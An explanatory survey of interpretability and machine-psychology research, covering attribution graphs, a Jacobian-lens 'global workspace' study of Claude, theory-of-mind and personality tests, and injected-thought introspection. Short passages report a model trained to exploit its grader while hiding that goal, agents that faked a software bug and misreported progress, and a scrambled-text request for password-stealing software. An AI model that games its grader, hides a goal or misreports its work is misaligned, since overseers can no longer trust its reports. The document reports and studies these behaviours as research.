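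In September 2026, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reported a clearer failure to reproduce the Haiku result. In the open models it examined, changes at the line break had no effect on the rhyme, and features that anticipate a rhyme were no more common at the line break than elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that its search looks for features that write a rhyming word and could miss a plan in some other form. On present evidence, many models prepare a rhyme before they reach it, but perhaps only some store it at the line break and write towards it.

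### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. They say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms even in those examples. Anthropic adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words.

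Attention causes some of the failures. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that it did so because "Sally" appeared earlier. The interesting step is how Haiku located the earlier "Sally". Earlier researchers had explained this step in much simpler models, where certain attention heads find the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The graph leaves it out because the Haiku researchers copied the attention pattern from the original model instead of explaining it. For the same reason, the graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War doesn't explain how Haiku identified 1945 as the right option.

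In other cases, the errors hide the mechanism. When the team asked Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, it refused. Almost every point in the graph over the scrambled words was an error, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan turn them off. To explain why Haiku makes up an answer about someone it doesn't know, a researcher has to find out why these features were inactive, but the standard graph doesn't include them.

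### Does the copy work like the original?

A more serious doubt is whether the mechanisms in a graph are the ones Haiku itself uses. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the corrected copy and in the original model, then comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, scoring about 0.8 on a measure where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is more trustworthy about one step than about a long chain of steps.

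The team's own interventions were also somewhat easy tests to pass. They usually changed whole groups of features, tried a range of layers and used the one with the largest effect. The way they made the change guaranteed some agreement between the graph and the intervention. So they put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento" in place of "Austin", which the method doesn't guarantee.

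The transcoder's training encourages it to skip steps. The penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all the weights with which the feature writes to later layers. If the feature writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, this length only doubles, because lengths in different directions combine as in Pythagoras' theorem. Four separate features, each writing to one layer, would have four times the length in total. Replacing several later features with one early feature therefore reduces the penalty.

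This has happened in a toy network that researchers wired by hand. The network first checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, then checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output, but all its active features read from the first layer, so it had collapsed two steps into one. Ameisen and colleagues give a possible example from a language model. Using a simpler transcoder for each layer, they found features for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced one another from layer to layer. The cross-layer version doesn't show this reinforcement. If it happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is less accurate, though easier to read.

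Addition raises the same doubt. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it moves forward, and add them much as the small network did with its clock face. The transcoder instead gives a list of separate combinations, such as "6 plus 9". In a joint review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric pattern into pieces like these. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, and Ameisen's team regards its features as high- and low-precision versions of the circular method. But a graph for 36 + 59 traces only one run of the procedure, so researchers have to compare many sums to find out how the model adds in general.

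### Open tools and automation

In May 2025, Anthropic released a free program for drawing attribution graphs of open models and a website for exploring them (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). By the time of the joint review, people had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site. Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku, also used Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin. Other tools followed, including the software library *CLT-Forge* (2026).

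Goodfire tried the method on a task that researchers had already studied in the small model GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. The transcoder's features favoured larger numbers, some only after particular starting years and others after any year. One feature favoured even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. These features gave a somewhat different explanation from the earlier one, probably because the transcoder's training favours narrow features. As with the video-game chip, testing the tool on something already understood lets researchers see what it adds or distorts.

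Researchers have also extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma 3 that takes images as well as words, though human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to a model that generates images. That model still produced broadly the same pictures when transcoders replaced 32 of its layers, with no errors added back.

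The copies are improving slowly. Researchers score a graph by how much of the influence on the answer runs through features instead of errors. A strict score counts only paths that run through features all the way back to the prompt, and a lenient one also gives partial credit to paths that include errors. On 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 on the strict score and 0.902 on the lenient one, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a simpler design. Even with the higher strict score, more than a third of the influence passes through errors somewhere between the prompt and the answer.

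The hours of human work may be easier to reduce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to group and label the features in a graph with less human labour. AI agents already describe single neurons, as in the work of Tigges and his colleagues. Describing a whole graph would also require testing whether its arrows are right.

### Compared with an experiment on an animal

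Anthropic compares the "rabbit" experiment to neuroscientists altering activity in a particular part of the brain. But the Haiku team had much better access to the model than anyone has to an animal's brain. They could change one group of features while holding the attention pattern fixed, whereas Randi's team had to combine results from many worms. Experimenters could disrupt a plan in mice preparing to move, but the Haiku team could replace one plan with another and see the result in the line of verse the model wrote.

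The Haiku team's interventions can put the rest of the model into an abnormal state, as silencing Nif can in a songbird's brain. The team often pushed features to negative values, which features never take on their own. In an experiment on opposites and synonyms, the researchers had to raise some features to six times their normal activation. Such changes may show what the model can do under unusual conditions rather than what it normally does.

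The physiologist also has the advantage that the LP neuron in a crab's stomach circuit exists however anyone analyses the circuit. The "rabbit" feature belongs to a transcoder, and another transcoder might divide up the same activity differently. Researchers could avoid this problem by drawing the graphs with the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues tried this and got worse results than with transcoders on all their measures, but Arora and his colleagues have since found circuits of neurons that are about as sparse as circuits of features.

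## A global workspace in a language model: a theory of the brain tested on AI

To make the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers at Anthropic started with a prompt and worked backwards from the model's answer. In July 2026, some of them published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study that started from a theory of the human brain. Global workspace theory, which has had mixed results in tests on people, holds that a thought is conscious when the brain makes it available to speech, memory and planning at once. Gurnee and colleagues asked whether anything inside Claude does the same job.

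The theory gave the team a list of properties to test. People can put a conscious thought into words, call it to mind on purpose, reason with it silently and use it for whatever task comes up. Most of the brain's work, such as keeping the body upright, goes on without conscious thought. The team searched Claude for internal representations that it could put into words, then tested whether those representations had the other properties.

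### The Jacobian lens

After a transformer's last layer, a fixed table of weights converts the residual stream into a score for every token. The model has no such table for earlier layers. The Jacobian lens translates the residual stream at those layers into tokens, based on which tokens the model would become more likely to produce, now or later in the text, if the residual stream changed slightly.

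This is a matter of slopes, as in training. The researchers compute how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a number at an earlier layer rises slightly. Mathematicians call the resulting table of slopes a Jacobian. The team averages it over a thousand prompts, over every position t in the text, and over every position t′ from there onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

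Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream after the last layer at position t′. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the model's own output step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the list, W converts it into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Sorting the shares gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to say.

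Averaging separates this general disposition from effects specific to one prompt. Suppose increasing some part of the activation by 0.1 raises the score for "spider" by 0.3 in one prompt and by 0.1 in another. The slopes are 3 and 1, so the average is 2. If the same change raises the score for "eight" by 0.2 in the first prompt, which asks about legs, and lowers it by 0.2 in the second, the slopes are 2 and −2, so the average is 0. This part of the activation then counts towards "spider" but not "eight". An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and applies the output step directly. The two methods agree closely in the last few layers, but the logit lens often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

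The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." Claude only counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which track its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", which relate to the instruction to introspect. The readings were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they switched to the token Claude was about to produce.

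The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. A model has more tokens in its vocabulary than numbers in its residual stream, so combining enough of these directions could probably reproduce any activation. The researchers therefore allow only a few at a time, usually no more than 25. The J-space is the set of activations that such combinations can produce. The J-space part of Claude's activations accounts for at most a tenth of their variation.

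### The five tests

To test whether Claude reports what is in the J-space, the team asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They then measured how strongly the activation pointed towards "Soccer" and towards "Rugby", and exchanged the two amounts without changing anything else. After this swap, Claude answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps moved the new item into Claude's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

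In the second test, of control, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a crooked painting, and "orange" was at the top of the lens's list in several layers. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". Like people who try not to think of a white bear, Claude had trouble ignoring a subject when told to. The subject appeared less often than when Claude was told to concentrate on it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned.

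When told more bluntly not to think about something, Claude nearly always failed. In trials with 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in the lens 82% of the time and a word beginning with "fail" 93% of the time, while Claude copied the sentence perfectly. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 30% and 17%. These words never appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself may have prompted the words, so they don't establish that Claude noticed its own failure.

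To test silent reasoning, the team used questions with an unstated middle step. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens shows "spider" before the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the right new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

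Swapping the middle step, "spider", worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" already contains a little of "8", which would let the swap change the answer directly. When the team changed a planned rhyme from "fight" to "light", the end of the line changed from "coming fight" to "morning light". This experiment didn't use a transcoder, and it supports the earlier finding from Claude 3.5 Haiku that a planned rhyme can affect the words before it.

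Flexible reuse was less reliable. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and Claude gave the right answer for China each time. If Claude had kept a separate record of the country for each kind of question, a single edit shouldn't have changed all the answers. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the team doubled the strength of the swaps. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because Claude represents small numbers in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

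The best evidence for selectivity came from passages in Spanish. When researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, Claude named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. Every task required Claude to use the passage's language, but only some depended on the J-space.

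In another experiment, Claude continued a text whose lines were all about the same width. It broke its lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers appeared in the lens and swapping the numbers had no effect. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered "46". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and replacing the forties with the sixties changed the answer to "S". Claude can therefore use information that is not in the J-space, and the same information can enter the J-space when a question requires it.

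### Removing the strongest words

The team then ablated the ten strongest lens directions at every token, across a range of layers. They spared any token already among Claude's ten most likely next words, since removing it would have stopped Claude from saying it. When they did this across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It still wrote fluently, and it judged whether a text was positive or negative, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its arithmetic suffered less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

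Anthropic writes in its summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The results don't fully fit this description, because Claude also got much worse at a trivia test, and few people would call remembering a fact a higher-order function. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space, but then automatic tasks would survive the ablation by definition. The Spanish passage is more convincing, because continuing a text and answering questions about it were already different kinds of task before anyone changed the model.

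### How close is this to the brain's workspace?

In global workspace theory, the workspace should also be structured to hold little at a time and to make what it holds available to many other processes. The J-space appears to operate from about 38% to 92% of the way through Claude's layers. Around 25 lens directions are typically active there at once, but many of them are variations on one idea. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read showed up anywhere in these layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 showed up once Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't reached yet. Claude seems to have been representing the category through its members.

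Claude's feed-forward layers amplify the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. Some attention heads also seem to specialise in copying J-space contents from one position to another. Disabling the top 1% of these heads changed Claude's most likely next token at only 5% of positions. But Claude could then report a concept the researchers had planted only 9% of the time, down from 54%.

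The match is poor in other respects. In the brain, loops of neurons keep a thought active, whereas information in a transformer passes through the layers once for each token. A transformer can imitate a loop only by using more layers, or by writing a token and reading it back. The team also did not find separate specialist processors, such as those for vision and hearing, whose outputs compete to enter the workspace.

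The evidence for ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing switch that the theory predicts, is partial. The team ended sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the model, it was close to the activation for one country or the other, and it flipped abruptly as the proportions changed. This resembles ignition, but the flip occurred in the activation as a whole and was only slightly sharper in the J-space, so it may be a general property of the middle layers rather than a sign of entry into a workspace.

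Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. When they ablated part of the J-space, Claude's descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The result is therefore evidence about Claude's writing and doesn't settle whether Claude feels anything.

The lens also finds only concepts that a single token can name. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a person has to put the two together. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how Claude relates the three. Neuroscientists have the same problem with concept cells, which can show that someone is thinking of Aniston and Kudrow without showing who teased whom.

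### What the invited reviewers made of it

Anthropic showed drafts to several experts and asked for comments. The most enthusiastic were Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's main developers. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they call the work "a landmark in consciousness research". They have an obvious interest in the theory's success, and Dehaene acknowledges using Claude Opus 4.8 to help with their first draft. But they also point out that the J-space has no dedicated neurons, while they expect, based on their theory, that the brain has special cells with long connections. They add that Claude has no body and doesn't form lasting memories from its conversations.

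Their most useful contribution was to propose tests that they already use on people. In one, which they believe requires conscious control, a person has to avoid an obvious response. Gurnee's team adapted it by giving Claude a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and asking it either to name the country or to name a different one. Ablating the direction for "France" in the early part of the workspace layers hardly affected how well Claude named France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different country. Later in the same layers, the ablation made "France" less likely under both instructions. This difference between depths would have been hard to guess from the lens readings alone.

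Another test concerns memory across a gap. Conditioning in animals seems to require conscious access when there's a delay between the signal and what follows it. To test Claude, the team used lists in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of other words between them. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space hurt Claude's predictions across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

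The other comments appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Most of Butlin and colleagues are from Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious. They break the main claim into three of increasing strength. The weakest is that Claude has some representations it can report and reason with, and they think the evidence for this is strong. The second is that these representations form a single stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects. They see signs of this but aren't convinced. The strongest is that the stream has the structure the theory describes, with separate modules that all receive the same information, and the study doesn't show that.

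They also question the evidence for broadcasting. The lens picks out directions that affect what the model says across many prompts, so we should expect them to have large effects inside the network. But each direction could produce its effects by a different route, without a common workspace.

Neel Nanda and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They built their lens from only 25 short prompts, which the original team's checks suggest is enough. Nanda reports that the core claims held up, but his results are mixed. Swaps had only a weak effect on what the model reported, and telling it to think of something worked moderately well. They also reproduced a result in which a model answers in one language but represents the answer in another.

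The tests of silent reasoning went worse. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda thinks mistakes by his team or a weaker model could be the reason. Swapping the middle step of a two-step question had an effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. He suspects that the questions were too easy and that the directions for, say, "France" and "Paris" were too closely related to tell the two steps apart. He still finds the evidence from Claude compelling, but this attempt doesn't show that the most interesting result, reasoning through an unspoken word, holds in other models.

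### A lens made of words

One objection is that anyone using a lens built from the model's vocabulary will find a workspace made of words. Gurnee and colleagues can partly answer this because they also built representations of concepts without the lens, for example by averaging Claude's activations over prompts about a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

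| What the researchers swapped | New item among the five likeliest when naming a choice | New answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space made up only about 6–7% of a concept's representation in the naming test and 10–15% in the reasoning test, but it accounted for most of the effect. These results are good evidence that the words the lens finds play a part in the reasoning rather than merely accompany it. They don't rule out a workspace that also holds things without names, because all these tests used named concepts and ended in a verbal answer.

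The researchers offer two explanations for why words might really be special. One is that Claude can only act by producing tokens, so it may be efficient to store intermediate results in a form close to the output. The other is that most of its input is also tokens. They predict that a model that also generates images could develop a visual part of the workspace, and looking for one would be a good test of these explanations. They also admit that their account may be incomplete.

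The lens's results also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen's includes single Chinese tokens that stand for whole phrases, and Nanda's team noticed that some meaning "what does this mean" appeared at ambiguous sentences, such as a line of verse that might have been prose. Weakening the directions for these tokens seemed to make the model worse at recognising the context, although the results are preliminary and the published examples are hand-picked. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have the same representations, but that a lens limited to single tokens can't label them.

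### What the theory of the brain added

The lens is useful whether or not the comparison with brains holds. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, and to hide this goal. On ordinary requests, including a multiplication, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's reply. Neither word appeared in a model without the hidden goal, and the logit lens missed both.

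The theory connected tests that researchers might otherwise have run separately. It gave them a reason to expect that Claude would reason with the same representations it can report, and that some skills would not need those representations. Either prediction could have failed. For example, the swap from Spanish to French might have changed everything Claude did with the passage, or it might have had no effect.

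The same idea led to a new training method. If Claude reasons silently with representations of things it could say, then teaching it what to say when interrupted should also change how it behaves without interruption. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on its principles partway through tasks. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale where 1 is completely dishonest, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the lens directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. In a second test, the same kind of ablation undid only part of the improvement. Nanda was impressed by the method but thinks other theories of how models work could also have suggested it.

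He makes a similar point about the workspace itself, without mentioning the brain. To compute (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass, a model has to store the 7 somewhere, and it makes sense for many circuits to use the same direction for it, just as programmers reuse one piece of code. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that a global workspace may be a universal solution that brains and AI models both arrive at. But researchers still dispute whether the brain has one, and studying Claude can't help with the predictions that failed in people, because they were about when and where the brain is active.

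The workspace explains only some of what Claude does. It explains why one edit can change Claude's answers about a country's capital, language and continent, because separate circuits use the same representation. It doesn't explain how Claude gets from webs to "spider", or from "spider" to "8". The lens finds the quantities Claude works with, but researchers still need other methods to trace the procedure that connects them. No one has worked out how a concept gets into the J-space, either. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't yet predict whether Claude will need the J-space for a given task.

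## Giving language models psychological tests

Psychologists have sometimes worked out what is inside a person from behaviour alone. In the nineteenth century, Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, because people can match almost any colour by mixing three lights. Physiologists first measured the three kinds directly in the 1960s. Some researchers hope to learn about language models from their behaviour too, before anyone can explain how the neurons work together.

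*Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) proposes treating a language model like a participant in a psychology experiment. The researcher changes the text given to the model and records its answers. The aim is to learn how the model does a task, whereas a benchmark measures how well it does it. The method works even when a model's weights are secret, and it is no harder to use on a large model than on a small one.

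A good experiment starts from a hypothesis about how a model should answer if it has a certain ability and how it should answer if it doesn't. Hagendorff and colleagues warn that a model may give the right answer for some other reason, so the experimenter needs control questions. They also warn that a model may have the ability and still fail, just as people who can do arithmetic sometimes get a sum wrong.

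### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and can't see inside. What does she think is in the bag? To answer "chocolate", you have to set aside what you know and consider what Sam knows. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and children usually start to pass tests of it between the ages of four and six.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave 40 tasks of this kind to 11 models. An assistant wrote new stories for them, since the classic ones were probably in the models' training data. Each task had eight versions. In one version of Sam's story, she should be wrong about what is in the bag. In three others she should be right, because she looks inside, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her the truth. The other four repeated these stories with the popcorn and chocolate swapped. Each version had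 one question about what was in the bag and one about what Sam believed. To pass the task, a model had to answer all 16 questions correctly, which guessing between two answers would achieve once in 65,536 attempts on average.

The oldest models passed no tasks, and two models from late 2022 and early 2023 passed 20%. GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies. After critics found problems with his first version, Kosinski added the stories in which Sam is right. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* reports that GPT-4 scored 90% on the first version.

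Ullman (2023), one of the critics, made small changes to Kosinski's stories in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* and gave them to GPT-3.5, then the best model in the study. When the bag was made of transparent plastic, the model still gave a 95% probability that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. The figure was 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when she had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thought the cat was in the basket.

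Ullman argues that a few such failures should count for more than many successes. If a machine answers a hundred problems like 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy answers, and we shouldn't say it is 99% of the way to multiplication.

Kosinski had argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind, or the tests don't measure it in people. Ullman rejects this choice. When we judge what someone's behaviour means, we also use what we know about how they produced it. We may think a person who wishes us a nice day is being friendly, for example, but we wouldn't think that of a recorded voice. A test can therefore be valid for children, who have read almost nothing, without being valid for a model trained on thousands of stories about misplaced objects. In psychologists' terms, the test's construct validity, the evidence that it measures the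 trait it is named after, doesn't automatically carry over from children to models.

A low score can mislead as well. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* compares models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did well on false beliefs and hints but badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Follow-up questions suggested that GPT-4 had drawn the right inference but was too cautious to commit to it. The weaker LLaMA2 models beat people on the faux pas test, apparently because they tended to answer that a character didn't know something, regardless of the story.

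### Newer models and a flower on a chest

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on seven of Ullman's eight changes and gave them to more recent models, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek R1. These models write out their reasoning before they answer. All of them now understood that someone can see into a transparent container when the story was about its label, and most of the other changes caused little trouble. Claude scored 10 out of 14 with its reasoning switched on and 7 with it off.

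But nearly every model failed on two of the changes. In one story, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. No model got this story right, and only GPT-5 earned partial credit when the containers were transparent and someone had moved the object.

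There are at least two explanations. Claude may have recognised the plot and given the usual answer. Pang, Pang and colleagues had already suggested, in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), that a model which infers a false belief about a transparent container has probably been trained on such tests. De Haan's team thinks the models instead fail to picture the scene, which people can picture without effort. Keller and Eisenmann cite evidence for a similar view, that many errors on Ullman's stories disappear when the researcher spells out that a person can see what is in a transparent bag. If so, the errors come from what the models don't know about bags, rather than about beliefs. Both explanations predict the same mistake, so we can't choose between them from the answers alone. It would also help to know how often people get the new stories wrong.

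*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) used a test that is harder to pass by recalling an answer. The model had to make characters believe particular things by moving people and objects between rooms, without talking to anyone. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the model could let him see her there, send him away and then move her. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. The participants had first passed two simple tasks of the same kind. People's results varied less, though, between settings such as a hospital and a wedding.

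The team also asked the models ordinary questions about the same situations. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about eight times higher when it only had to answer questions than when it had to act. With that gap, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would succeed at only about 53% of the tasks that required action. GPT-5 did about equally well at both. A good questionnaire score is therefore some evidence of how a model will act, but the strength of that evidence depends on the model.

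Researchers can sometimes learn more about people than about models from these tests. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave 41 open models, mostly small ones, passages about an object that is moved, and compared the probabilities each model gave to the old and new locations. Only 14 models reliably distinguished between a character who had seen the object move and one who hadn't. The best were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Both people and models were more inclined to expect a false belief when the passage ended with "John thinks" instead of "John looks". The size of this effect in people was within the range for the models, so people could have picked it up from patterns in language. But whether John had seen the object move affected people more than any of the models, which suggests that people also use something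 besides those patterns.

### Personality questionnaires

It is easy to give a language model a personality test, in which it rates how strongly it agrees with statements such as "I like order", but something other than the statement may determine its answer. Suppose a model chooses the option labelled A 70% of the time, regardless of what that option means. It will then appear to agree with most statements if A means "agree", and to disagree with most of them if the labels are swapped. Averaged over both labellings, it agrees half the time, which reveals nothing about its personality.

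In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner gave 43 models questions from a US census survey. The order and labels of the options largely determined the answers. When the researchers randomised the order to remove this effect, the answers were close to random.

Newer chat models answer more consistently, but their answers may be consistently biased toward traits that people see as desirable. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, varied how many items they gave a model at once. More items made the personality test easier to recognize, and the model's answers became more extraverted, more conscientious and less anxious. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the population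 to about the 88th percentile. Reversing the wording of the items reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

A stable score would still need to predict how a model behaves. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) compares models' descriptions of themselves with their behaviour in tasks that involve, for example, taking risks or giving in to a user's opinion. The training that turns a raw model into an assistant made its self-descriptions more stable and more like a person's, but they didn't reliably predict what it did. Telling a model to adopt a personality changed its questionnaire answers much more reliably than its behaviour.

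Serapio-García and colleagues, however, reported that larger chat models gave reliable and valid personality scores under particular prompts, and that changing the prompted personality also changed the social media posts the models wrote. But writing posts in a certain style is close to answering a questionnaire in that style, so this is weaker evidence of the scores' validity than if they had correctly predicted whether a model would cut corners in a long programming task. Hagendorff and colleagues recommend treating such a score as a property of one model with one prompt, rather than of the model itself.

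### Ten million human choices

A language model can also serve as a theory of human behavior. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) collected over ten million choices made by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments and wrote them out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B further on these transcripts to make a model called Centaur. The training adjusted a set of added weights about 0.15% of the size of the original model.

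The team tested Centaur on people whose choices it hadn't seen. Its average error per choice, measured the same way as in ordinary language-model training, was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. An error of 0.44 corresponds to giving the option a person chose a probability of about 64%, and an error of 0.56 corresponds to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one comparison. It also predicted choices when the team changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in a test of logical reasoning unlike anything in its extra training.

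This is impressive, since psychologists usually need a new model for each kind of task. But neuroscientists argue over whether a good prediction amounts to an explanation, and Centaur has prompted the same argument. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave Centaur a memory test in which people can repeat about seven digits, and it repeated up to 256. A theory of human memory should explain why people stop at about seven, and a model that can repeat 256 evidently lacks the limitation that stops them.

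Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested how Centaur makes its predictions by removing the instructions from some of the experiments, or replacing them with an order always to choose option J. In some tasks, Centaur still predicted people's original choices better than the specialised models did. A person given that order would have chosen J, so Centaur must have been relying partly on patterns in the sequence of choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) objects that predicting someone's next choice from their real earlier choices is much easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. The paper reports that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it ran on its own earlier choices.

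Binz and colleagues' partial answer was to use Centaur to find predictable choices that a simple theory had missed. In one experiment, people chose between two products using experts' ratings. The team used another language model to generate a rule that people might follow, then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule didn't. This led them to a better rule, which was still short enough to write down and predicted about as well as Centaur. Centaur didn't explain the choices itself, but the researchers could use it to measure how much the first rule left unexplained and find where it failed.

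### Asking a model about its own state

Psychologists also ask people what they are thinking. Claude's false account of how it adds two numbers is a good reason to be careful with such reports from a model. But AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists, because they can put a known "thought" into a model and check whether the model reports it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude could notice a concept injected into its activations in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern for a concept such as "bread" by comparing Claude's activations for that word with those for other words, much as the J-space researchers did. He then told Claude that he could inject thoughts into its mind and would do so in some trials, and asked whether it noticed one. He added the pattern to Claude's residual stream while it processed the question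 and answered. In one trial he injected a pattern for text in capital letters, and Claude reported something that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

A trial counted as a hit if Claude reported an injected thought and identified it correctly. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 did so in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to notice anything. If its false alarm rate were above 3%, that would happen less than one time in twenty, so the hits weren't lucky guesses by a model that often says yes. Claude still missed most injections. It didn't report weak ones, and strong ones could make it talk about the concept without reporting anything unusual.

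An injected pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely, so Claude could name it without detecting anything. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call this causal bypassing, meaning that the planted state causes an accurate report by a route that doesn't involve awareness of the state. The initial "yes" is therefore more informative than the word Claude names, because there is no obvious reason for a bread pattern to make "yes" more likely. Lindsey checked that the injections didn't make Claude say yes to every question. This makes a trivial explanation less likely, though Claude may only be detecting that something is abnormal and then saying whichever word is most likely.

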